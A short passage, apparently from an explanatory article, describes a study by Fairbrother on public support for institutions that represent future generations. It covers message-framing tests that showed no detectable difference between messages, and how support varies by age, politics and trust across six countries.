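Fairbrother also tested four messages, including one that mentioned the cost to people alive today and another that said long-term planning could reduce catastrophic risks to humanity. Support did not differ detectably between people who read different messages. By his description, everyone read one of the four, so the experiment shows that the messages had about the same effect, but not whether they changed support compared with no message.

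The kinds of people who support these institutions differ between countries. Younger people were more supportive in Sweden, Italy and the US, but older people were more supportive in India and Nigeria. Support was higher on the left in Sweden and on the right in the US. Trust in existing institutions predicted support more consistently, since people with more trust were generally more supportive in all six countries. An American campaigner who assumed that young people were the most likely to support future generations would probably start with the wrong audience in Nigeria.
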